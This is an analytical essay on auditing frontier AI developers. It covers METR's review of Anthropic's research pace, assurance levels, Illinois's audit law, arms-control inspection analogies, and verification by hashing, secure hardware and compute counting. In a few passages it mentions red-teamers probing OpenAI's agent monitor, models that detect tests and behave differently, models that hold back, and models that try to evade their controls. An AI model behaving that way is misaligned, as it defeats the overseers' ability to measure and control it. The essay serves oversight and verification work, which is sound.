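Financial auditors deal with this by checking in two directions. They start from an entry in the accounts and look for the invoice, which shows that the entry is genuine. They also start from invoices and delivery notes and look for the matching entries, which shows whether anything is missing. For an AI developer, the second check would start from evidence that testing leaves elsewhere:

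- logs of the jobs that ran on the company's computers, which should match the tests in the set;
- bills from cloud providers and from contractors who wrote or graded the tests;
- the test plan, the numbering of the records, and messages in which staff discuss results.

If the logs contain 212 runs and the company supplied 200 records, it has to explain the other 12. The reason may be ordinary, such as runs that crashed. The company also owns most of these sources, so it could alter them if it were determined to cheat, but it would have to make several sets of records agree and involve more people. The auditor should also ask a senior manager to sign a statement that the set is complete. The manager would then face much more serious consequences if missing records were discovered later, though the signature doesn't prove that the set is complete.

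### Interviews, independent tests and the report

Interviews help an auditor learn which records exist and what they mean. Staff may know that a test was rerun until the model passed, even if the file contains only the last run. They also need to feel safe saying so, which is harder at a company that has just dismissed safety researchers, as OpenAI did in October 2026. Under Apollo's terms, its evaluators can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule keeps rumors about the company from being published, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish the most candid evidence it is likely to get.

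The auditor should then run its own tests, because records can't reveal a problem that nobody at the company looked for. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI trying to defeat the system that monitors its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified the repairs when Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentioned the exercise. An audit agreement should therefore include a return visit to check repairs.

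The final report should state the claim, the standard, the work done, the verdict and the limits. The company needs a chance to correct factual errors, but it can use that chance to negotiate the verdict. METR handled this well in May. It published its original review beside an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. It also explained the differences and told readers to rely on the original.

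Redaction is the hardest part to negotiate. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can ask awkward questions, but it is part of the organisation under review, so it would be better to send the findings to a regulator.

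### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same verdict on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence a verdict deserves. Audits become longer as the level rises, from a time-limited review of one system at AAL-1 to continuous verification at AAL-4.

| Level | Access and scope | Resistance to deception | Position in January 2026 |
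|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, mainly about a particular system | Low: the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and a view of risks across the company | Moderate: the auditor relies less on the company's statements | Achievable soon |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | High: the auditor takes few assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
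| AAL-4 | The same range, checked continuously | The auditor can rule out any deception that matters to the verdict | Not yet feasible |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It calls for research and early trials to make the top two levels practical. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work from more auditing, but the recommendation is fairly modest. The paper acknowledges that nobody can yet catch a leading developer that is seriously trying to deceive its auditor.

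For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR's evaluators were pleased with the process but thought it would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

An AAL-1 audit works best on a secretive company that is honest but dislikes publicity. It provides little reassurance if the company may be hiding something, and outsiders can't always tell beforehand which kind of company they face.

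An audit's findings also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A new model, a serious incident or a different monitoring system would trigger a new review of the affected parts.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough example so far is METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own list of what it examined, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also includes forecasts of how a future model would perform.

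*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through the audit, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. This is a pity, because a company's division of compute is one of the few things about safety that an auditor can quantify.

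Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine scores from many tests.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
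| The index, in METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index, under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October. Anthropic's staff had estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which was sensible because an experiment that takes minutes to write may still wait days for a training run.

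Much of this caution was missing from the headlines. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks. An auditor that wants the public to understand its verdict probably has to state the main limitation in the same sentence as the number.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than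 "less than two". The public sentence may have been literally true, but it left out most of the company's doubt, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the omission.

The figure mattered because it was at about the level of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought from the published report that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed, so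 METR's findings don't fully explain the announcement, though they had made it harder for the company to wait.

The review was also slow compared with the progress it measured. METR's verdict on Anthropic's models as of 15 July appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If the company's pace had doubled, it would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months.

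### What readers can conclude when the evidence is hidden

The redactions removed most of METR's best evidence. Bot Mutiny lists the main gaps: key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. The company's reason, that the details could help rivals go faster, is at least specific. A measure of which research methods work best would be very useful to a rival, and the redactions cover roughly what one would expect if the reason were genuine.

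The published part alone supports the view that progress at Anthropic sped up, but leaves open whether the increase was slight or nearly threefold. Readers have to rely on METR for anything firmer.

Readers can treat an auditor's verdict like the result of a medical test that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a claim is true, and the auditor endorses 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones. An endorsement then raises the probability that the claim is true to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. If the auditor endorsed 60% of false claims to keep the company friendly, the same endorsement would raise the probability to only about 57%. When readers can't see the evidence, how much they should trust the verdict depends almost entirely on the auditor's competence and independence.

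Mowshowitz reads the redactions as a hint that METR has a stronger case for rapid acceleration than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. The team was not unanimous either. Seeing the redacted evidence therefore might not settle the matter.

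A verdict deserves more weight when the company would rather not hear it. METR's criticism of the August risk report meets this test, since Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain from it. It is less clear whether the estimate of the pace of progress was unwelcome. Rapid progress alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but it may appeal to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

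However honest the auditor is, outside scientists can't reuse hidden data, find errors in the analysis or test other explanations. Even Cotra had to argue from the public version of the report. A second auditor with the same access would help, because two independent teams are less likely to make the same mistake. It would also help if an official could read the full report. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for it, but that would be clumsy, and a statute could require such disclosure routinely.

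### Illinois's audit duty and the FRONTIER Act

So far, evaluators have depended on companies to invite them. From 2028, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will instead require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. California and New York do not require this.

The Illinois duty is well suited to a company that publishes little. The public gets a redacted audit report, someone outside the company sees the safety documents in full, and the company can't cancel the audit because it dislikes the likely result. The audit's value will depend on how specific the company's framework is and how strictly "independent" is interpreted. A vague framework gives an auditor little to test, so officials should want auditors to comment on the framework's quality as well as on whether the company followed it.

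Anthropic thinks that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accountants face stricter rules, which extend to close personal relationships with the people they audit. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR would pass such a test, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. In the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Auditors should at least disclose such conflicts. In a field this small, banning all social ties would probably leave nobody to do the audits, but banning job talks during an audit and for some months afterwards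 seems workable.

The FRONTIER Act is still only a proposal in Congress. A federal audit requirement would spare developers a separate audit for each state that copies Illinois, but a weak requirement could make matters worse if it replaced the one in Illinois. Illinois has partly guarded against this by accepting federal incident rules only if they come with equivalent audits.

### Payment, staffing and incumbents

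An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and slightly more for consulting work, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories there had been hiring their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less.

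The reform is a good model, although it changed several things at once and measuring smoke is easier than judging a safety test. A state could keep a list of accredited auditors, charge developers a fee and assign the auditors itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests less drastic measures: standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, research into other ways of paying auditors, and a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. The United States created such a body for accountants after Enron.

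METR and Transluce avoid the simplest form of the problem by taking no payment from the companies, though they accept free use of models or computing power. They still need the companies' permission to do their work, and METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. An unpaid auditor that the company can shut out next year is only somewhat more independent than a paid one. A legal right of access would increase its independence more than a change in funding would.

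Other arrangements make it hard to tell an auditor from a supplier. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is one of four groups named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting for OpenAI. It may be very useful, but it should not count as an audit.

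Auditors are also scarce. METR's work at Anthropic took about half a person-year, and Apollo's pilot will take about two, each for a narrow set of questions. METR is involved at both companies, and all six signatories of the Accord promised to hire an auditor by the end of December 2026. Gyges lists METR's small staff as one reason METR can't be a real check on Anthropic. Requiring deep audits of every company at once would probably produce shallow audits that sound thorough.

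The shortage of auditors is a reason to phase audits in, but it could be overcome. If ten developers each needed a team of ten all year, the industry would need 100 people, fewer than many accounting firms have in one office. They would need rare skills, but not all the same ones. An accountant can check whether records are complete, and a biologist can judge a test about viruses, without knowing how to train a model. Anthropic already uses SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR. Illinois's 2028 start gives firms time to hire, though the best candidates can usually earn more at the companies they would be auditing.

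The last objection is that audits protect the largest companies. Much of an audit's cost is fixed. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million and 0.01% of the revenue of one that earned $50 billion. Large developers are also likely to shape the standards, since auditors learn what good practice looks like by visiting them. A newcomer with a different but equally safe method might then fail a checklist based on the large developers' methods.

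Illinois's revenue threshold spares small companies most of this burden. For companies above it, regulators can match the depth of an audit to the danger, with AAL-1 for most developers and AAL-2 for those at the frontier. They can also let a company show that its own method meets the same goal. An audit may help a newcomer, because a hospital or bank unfamiliar with the company could rely on the verdict instead of the company's reputation. That benefit depends on the audit's price, so a fee that rises with revenue would be fairer than a flat one.

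## Checking a claim while protecting secrets

Audits of AI developers have so far depended on showing secrets to a few trusted people, so a company that trusts no outsider can refuse to be audited. States have the same difficulty when they inspect each other's weapons, and some of their arrangements protect commercial secrets as well as military ones. Cryptography and specially designed chips may protect secrets better, because they can let people confirm some facts about a model without ever seeing it.

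### Why inspection can reveal too much

Rival states could often save a great deal of money by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds that the usual explanation, fear that the other side will cheat in secret, does not fully account for this, because a state could prove that it was keeping its promise by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. But those inspectors would also learn things that would help in a war. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may show how best to attack the base.

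A workable deal needs monitoring that catches cheating often enough to deter it. The monitoring must also reveal little enough that the inspecting side would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much detection is enough. In simplified form, a state has no reason to cheat if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the state's reward for keeping the deal, which it loses if anyone discovers the effort. G is its gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. If S is 10, G is 30, k is 1 and λ is 0.2, the right-hand side is 5 and the left-hand side is 2 + 8τ, so monitoring must catch at least 37.5% of efforts that have not yet succeeded. If G were 40, monitoring would have to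 catch at least 62.5%.

The state's need to protect its other secrets limits how much monitoring it can accept. If it could safely accept monitoring that caught half of all attempts to arm, but nothing more intrusive, a deal would be possible when arming was worth 30 but not when it was worth 40. Coe and Vaynman show that if exposing those secrets carried no danger, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

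"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" argues that monitoring thorough enough to confirm a state's compliance can also threaten its security. The paper tests this on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The most troubling case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. He had good reason to fear the visits, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. An AI company that turns an inspector away may be hiding something, or it may distrust the inspector.

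Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit large warships because spies could count them in the shipyards. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, because those limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how better design can help verification protect secrets. Satellites could not reliably follow missiles on mobile launchers, so the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but later concluded that it could not accept them at its own factories. The final arrangement included a sensor at a missile plant that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical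 details of the permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman suggest three other things that should ease the trade-off. A neutral third party can inspect a state and report only whether it complied, if both sides trust the inspector and neither can infiltrate it. Better satellites and other sensors can make some inspections unnecessary. Open societies are also easier to monitor from outside, since they have fewer secrets for an inspector to stumble on. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that a better tool for observing compliance may also be a better tool for espionage, which makes states less willing to accept it.

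The trade-off should usually be milder for a company than for a state. A regulator doesn't sell AI models, so it can act as the neutral third party, and a company that loses a secret stands to lose money or market share rather than a war. In the formula, S might be access to government contracts and G the profit from releasing a model without the tests the company had promised. But frontier developers store many secrets in the same place. The log that shows how long a training run lasted may also show how the company trains its models, and the same chips may serve customers and run experiments. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the dilemma such overlap creates for states, which want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones.

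An article in War on the Rocks applies the trade-off to AI agreements between states but questions whether arms control is a good strategic analogy. Some arms control treaties depended on each side accepting that neither could win, whereas a state that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly has less reason to hold back. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, published by Perry World House, similarly argues that rivals must want a deal before the details of verification matter. Within one country, a statute removes much of this problem because it applies whether or not the company wants it.

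### Managed access at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets states make toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) therefore inspects ordinary chemical companies, which have valuable recipes to protect. Under managed access, the two sides agree to limit what inspectors see, as long as the inspectors can still check compliance.

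The process begins with a declaration. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires each state to list sites that made more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents. The list includes each site's owner, address and main activities, but gives the site's output only as a broad range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

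The OPCW selects these sites at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each one. It gives at least 120 hours' notice and normally inspects for no more than 24 hours. Inspectors check that the plant's activities match the declaration and that it is not making any of the most dangerous chemicals, listed in the treaty's Schedule 1. At sites that handle listed chemicals, they also compare the amounts the plant received with the amounts it used, sold or threw away.

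The Chemical Weapons Convention lists ways to protect secrets during an inspection, several of which have plausible equivalents at an AI developer.

| Protection at a chemical plant | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers and cover unrelated equipment | Hide code and data that the claim does not concern |
| Analyse samples only for listed chemicals | Report only whether a test score passes an agreed limit |
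| Let inspectors choose some of the buildings at random | Let auditors choose some of the test records at random |
| In exceptional cases, admit a single inspector to an area | Let a single specialist read the most dangerous test questions |

An inspected state may cover a machine, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the machine has nothing to do with chemical weapons. It might lift part of the cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. This duty makes managed access stricter than the redaction rules in the American state laws, which do not require a developer to prove by other means what the redacted text would have shown.

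Companies also have a reason not to hide too much. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for inspected firms, warns that routine use of these protections will arouse suspicion and lead to more questions. If inspectors can't get enough access or records to reach a conclusion, they report an "uncertainty", which every member state sees. In Britain, a company that denies inspectors enough access can face prosecution.

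Sampling is rare. Site staff take the samples while inspectors and government escorts watch, and the analysis takes place at the plant if possible. At an ordinary chemical plant, samples can go to an outside laboratory only if the result is still unclear and the state agrees. Limits on what inspectors may test for let them learn whether a nerve agent is present without learning the recipe for the company's paint or pesticide.

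Confidential data gets similar treatment. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires inspectors to ask for the minimum they need and to keep no record of irrelevant information they happen to see. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, and inspection reports contain only facts about compliance. According to the British guide, before the team leaves, officials check that it has erased its computers' hard drives, and the company must consent before any document leaves the site.

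These protections aren't perfect. Under the annex, the OPCW can discipline staff who leak secrets but is not liable for their breaches, so a company could lose a valuable formula and have no claim against the OPCW. Hackers also target the organisation. Its director-general said in March 2026 that it had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the previous autumn. An office holding every frontier developer's secrets would be at least as attractive a target, which is a good reason to leave as much evidence as possible on the company's premises.

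The OPCW completed 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, 130 at ordinary plants and 70 at sites that work with listed chemicals (OPCW, 2026). It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but warned that travel costs, restrictions in some countries and poor security might prevent it from finishing the 2026 programme. Britain received five inspections in 2025, three of them at industrial sites. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) says that all five ended without unresolved issues.

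The Chemical Weapons Convention is strong evidence that inspectors can routinely enter private firms without the firms' secrets making the arrangement unworkable. It is weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a determined cheat, because very few of the firms they inspect, such as paint and pesticide makers, want to produce nerve agents. A state that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of almost any site with 12 hours' notice, but no state had ever done so when the British guide appeared. An AI developer could have more reason than a chemical firm to resist inspection, because inspectors might object to its main product.

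### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but contains no verification measures. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* (Whitehair and Brugger) describes the attempt to add some. States began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995, and by 2001 they had a 210-page draft. Its system of declarations, visits and investigations broadly resembled the one for chemical weapons.

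On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no amendment would make it acceptable. USINFO (2001), an American government news service, quotes its objections that the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States thought that even the least monitoring that would work was more than it could safely accept. The talks then collapsed.

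Biology makes the trade-off harsher. A chemical inspector can compare the tonnes of material entering a plant with the tonnes leaving it, but an inspector could easily overlook a missing vial of bacteria, which can grow into a dangerous quantity within days. A sample may also contain the whole secret, since anyone who obtains a drug company's improved strain can grow more of it.

AI resembles both cases. Large training runs need big data centres full of expensive chips, and those centres are as hard to hide as a chemical works. The finished model is more like the bacterial strain, because a thief who copies the weights has the entire product. It is therefore much easier for a company to accept an inspection of its data centre than to hand over its model.

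Commercial secrecy was only one reason the protocol failed. The United States also wanted to protect national security information, and CBS News' *U.S. Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Pact* notes that the country had recently rejected international initiatives on climate change and small arms. A government more willing to sign such agreements might have tried to amend the text. Still, the case shows that applying the chemical rules to another field may not be enough, and that AI inspectors will need methods that don't expose model weights.

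### Hashed commitments to records

Sampling can't find failed tests whose records the company has already removed, but a hash function can reveal the removal. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing one letter of the file changes the string completely. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces the same string.

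The company's systems could send a regulator a hash of each test record as soon as the test finished. The hash reveals nothing useful about the result, as long as the system adds a long random number to the record before hashing it. Without that number, anyone could hash the words "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched. An auditor could later request the records and compare them with the hashes on file to find any that were missing or altered.

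A company can also combine many hashes into one by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. The regulator would store only that short final hash. To prove that one record belongs to a set of a million, the company has to reveal only that record and about 20 hashes, because each round of pairing halves the number of hashes and about 20 rounds reduce a million to one. The company would keep the other records to itself.

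A hash proves only that a record hasn't changed since the company filed the hash. If someone records a failure as a pass, the false record will still match its hash. The company might also run a test without recording it. It should therefore file a hash of a numbered test plan before testing starts, and an auditor should still compare the records with the computer logs.

Hashing takes little computation, even for the weights of the largest models, and software developers use it every day to confirm that files are intact. A regime would have to add a rule about which records companies must hash, and when.

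### Tests inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. Nvidia has built this feature into its leading AI chips since the H100. An outside tester could use it to examine a model without receiving the weights, and the company would not see the tester's questions.

Both sides first inspect and approve the program that will run the test. The company then loads the encrypted weights and the tester loads the encrypted questions. The program puts the questions to the model, grades the answers and releases only the score. The hardware also signs a statement identifying the program that ran, and the program can add hashes of the weights and the questions to that statement. This lets the company keep its weights secret and the tester keep its questions secret. Keeping the questions secret is valuable in a test about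 making viruses, because they may be dangerous and a company that knew them could train the model to do badly.

The arrangement replaces trust in a person with trust in the hardware's maker and in the keys inside the chip. This is a serious weakness if the company owns the building. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the signing keys from Intel processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. A company with such a key could sign a statement about a test that never happened. Inspectors could reduce this risk by keeping the machine in a room that neither side can enter alone.

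The company might also load a weaker model than the one it sells. To rule this out, the hash of the tested weights must match one from the servers customers use, so those servers must produce signed statements too. A match still doesn't show that the test measured the model's full capabilities, because some models can detect a test and behave differently in it.

Secure hardware has already run large models commercially. In November 2025, Google announced that some phone features would use its Gemini models in a sealed environment, so that even Google could not read users' data. This system was designed for privacy, however, and proving a safety result to a suspicious inspector requires stronger protection against the machine's owner.

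### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind inspector suspects that a red ball and a green ball are identical. The inspector hides them, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. A person who sees colour can always tell whether the inspector swapped them, but a bluffer will guess correctly only half the time. A bluffer has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row, so 20 correct answers can convince the inspector that the balls differ without revealing which one is red.

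For an AI model, the company commits to the weights with a hash and agrees on a set of questions with the tester. The company's computer then produces the answers and a mathematical proof that the committed model gave them. The tester can check the proof on an ordinary computer without having the weights or trusting any chip. Like a test in secure hardware, the proof shows what a particular model answered, but not whether the questions were good.

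The main obstacle is the amount of computing the proof requires. *zkLLM* (Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, 2024) reports taking just under 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which a modern AI chip can run in less than a second. At that rate, proving the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take about ten days, and frontier models are much larger. Proving an entire frontier training run would take far too long. The method may first be useful for spot checks, in which a tester picks a few answers to be proved after the company has given them all.

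### Counting compute

Training compute is easier to check than most facts about a model, because it depends on physical equipment. The inputs are the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how much of their capacity the work used. Consider a company with 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, of which training uses 40%:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second

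10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days

The company would need that long to reach the threshold in the American state laws. The time depends on how many chips the company has and how efficiently it uses them.

| Chips | Capacity used | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 2,894 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,157 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 289 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 116 |
| 100,000 | 40% | 29 |

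A company that has never had more than 1,000 of these chips cannot have trained a model above the threshold in the past year, because the training would take more than three years even at perfect efficiency. Many chips run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers, but the training would still take about 19 months. A regulator could accept this conclusion without seeing any code, data or weights.

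A count of 10,000 chips is less conclusive. If the company bought them six months ago and used 40% of their capacity, it would have completed about 62% of the operations needed to reach the threshold. But 40% is only a typical figure, and at full capacity the company would have passed the threshold in under four months. A regulator that wants certainty should base its calculation on the chips' maximum speed, and ask for more evidence when the company could have passed the threshold at that speed but not at typical use.

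If a company has 100,000 chips, an inspector can rule out almost nothing by counting them. The company may have used them all year to answer customers' questions, or it may have used some of them to train a model it never mentioned. At 40% of capacity, the chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, so a training run of 10^26 operations would use only 8% of that total. An inspector whose estimate of total use was wrong by 10% could miss the whole run.

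*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could account for that work more precisely. The report draws on 18 expert interviews and considers agreements between states to oversee thousands of AI chips running for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the company had described its declared uses accurately, that known data centres had no undeclared uses, and that nobody had a hidden data centre.

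Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, any one of which could in principle do the job if it were fully built. Three are technical:

- **Security features on the chips.** The chips keep traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. This could leave the smallest margin of error, but the inspector has to trust the chips' suppliers and may have to replace insecure ones.
- **Network taps.** Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips, and software compares it with the declared work. Some versions would fit existing equipment, although the strongest need new hardware around the chips.
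- **Physical sensors.** Power meters and similar instruments help to estimate how much work a data centre did. A separate, trusted group of chips repeats part of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result.

The other three layers rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. They need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie. Using several layers makes sense because they fail in different ways. A forged chip signature would not change the reading on the electricity meter, and an engineer who noticed the forgery might report it.

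The network tap is the clearest technical example of the trade-off between transparency and security, because a device that records all traffic between chips could be used to steal the model. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet the devices thoroughly and to keep the analysis confidential. They also advise caution with tools that could both monitor chips and shut them down, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

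In July 2025, many of these technologies did not exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Baker and colleagues expected that a violator could get around the technical layers until research made substantial progress. Security features on chips were already common, but mainly to protect ordinary customers from hackers. Simple chip counts are possible now, but a precise account of a large data centre would depend on technology that is still being researched.

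A chip count covers only the chips that the inspector knows about. If a company declares 10,000 and secretly rents another 10,000 from a cloud provider, it can reach the threshold in about 145 days instead of 289. The company could also start from another developer's open-weight model and use its own chips only for the additional training. Finding such omissions requires evidence from outside the company, such as sales records, electricity use or the cloud provider's bills.

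Developers will object that the number of chips they have is itself a secret. One answer, based on the chemical declarations, is for a company to declare a range publicly and show an inspector the exact inventory. The inspector would report only whether the company could have passed the threshold.

### Which safety claims these methods can check

Suppose a developer announces that it was safe to release its new model because, in tests before release, the model correctly answered fewer than 50 of 500 questions about making viruses. An inspector could check most of the factual parts of this claim without taking any secrets away. Hashes filed at the time would show when the tests took place and whether the company later changed any records. The inspector could also rerun the test in secure hardware to check the score, and compare hashes to check that the tested model was the one on sale.

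Claims about security can be only partly checked. Under managed access, an inspector could confirm that a company stores its weights on isolated machines, and could choose at random which staff accounts to examine. These checks would catch many false descriptions of the company's defences, but would not show that the defences could stop a skilled thief. None of these tools can establish that a model has never tried to evade its controls. They can show that nobody altered the logs, but the company's monitoring may have failed to recognise the attempts that matter most.

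None of these methods can check whether the "therefore" in the developer's announcement is justified. It rests on someone's judgment that the 500 questions covered the ways the model might help, that 50 correct answers was an acceptable limit, and that the model had not held back. Baker and colleagues make the same point about treaties, where inspectors might prove that a model scored below a limit, but a separate analysis would need to show that the limit addresses the danger. This is one reason better technology alone will not get auditors to the highest AI Assurance Levels.

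Assessing whether a company's judgement is sound requires human reviewers who understand the subject, can read the company's reasoning and are free to disagree with it. Managed access can let them do this in a locked room, but competent reviewers may still reach different conclusions. A company could make its judgement slightly easier to assess by filing a hash of its risk forecast before each release and revealing the forecast a year later. Several years of accurate forecasts would count in its favour, although a careless company could build the same record by luck when forecasting very rare disasters.

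## Gathering evidence without the company's help

Managed access, hashes and secure hardware all require the company's cooperation. If it refuses, outsiders can still test any model it has released, hear from people who work there, and read documents that it files for other reasons or is legally compelled to hand over.

### How an institute tests a model from outside

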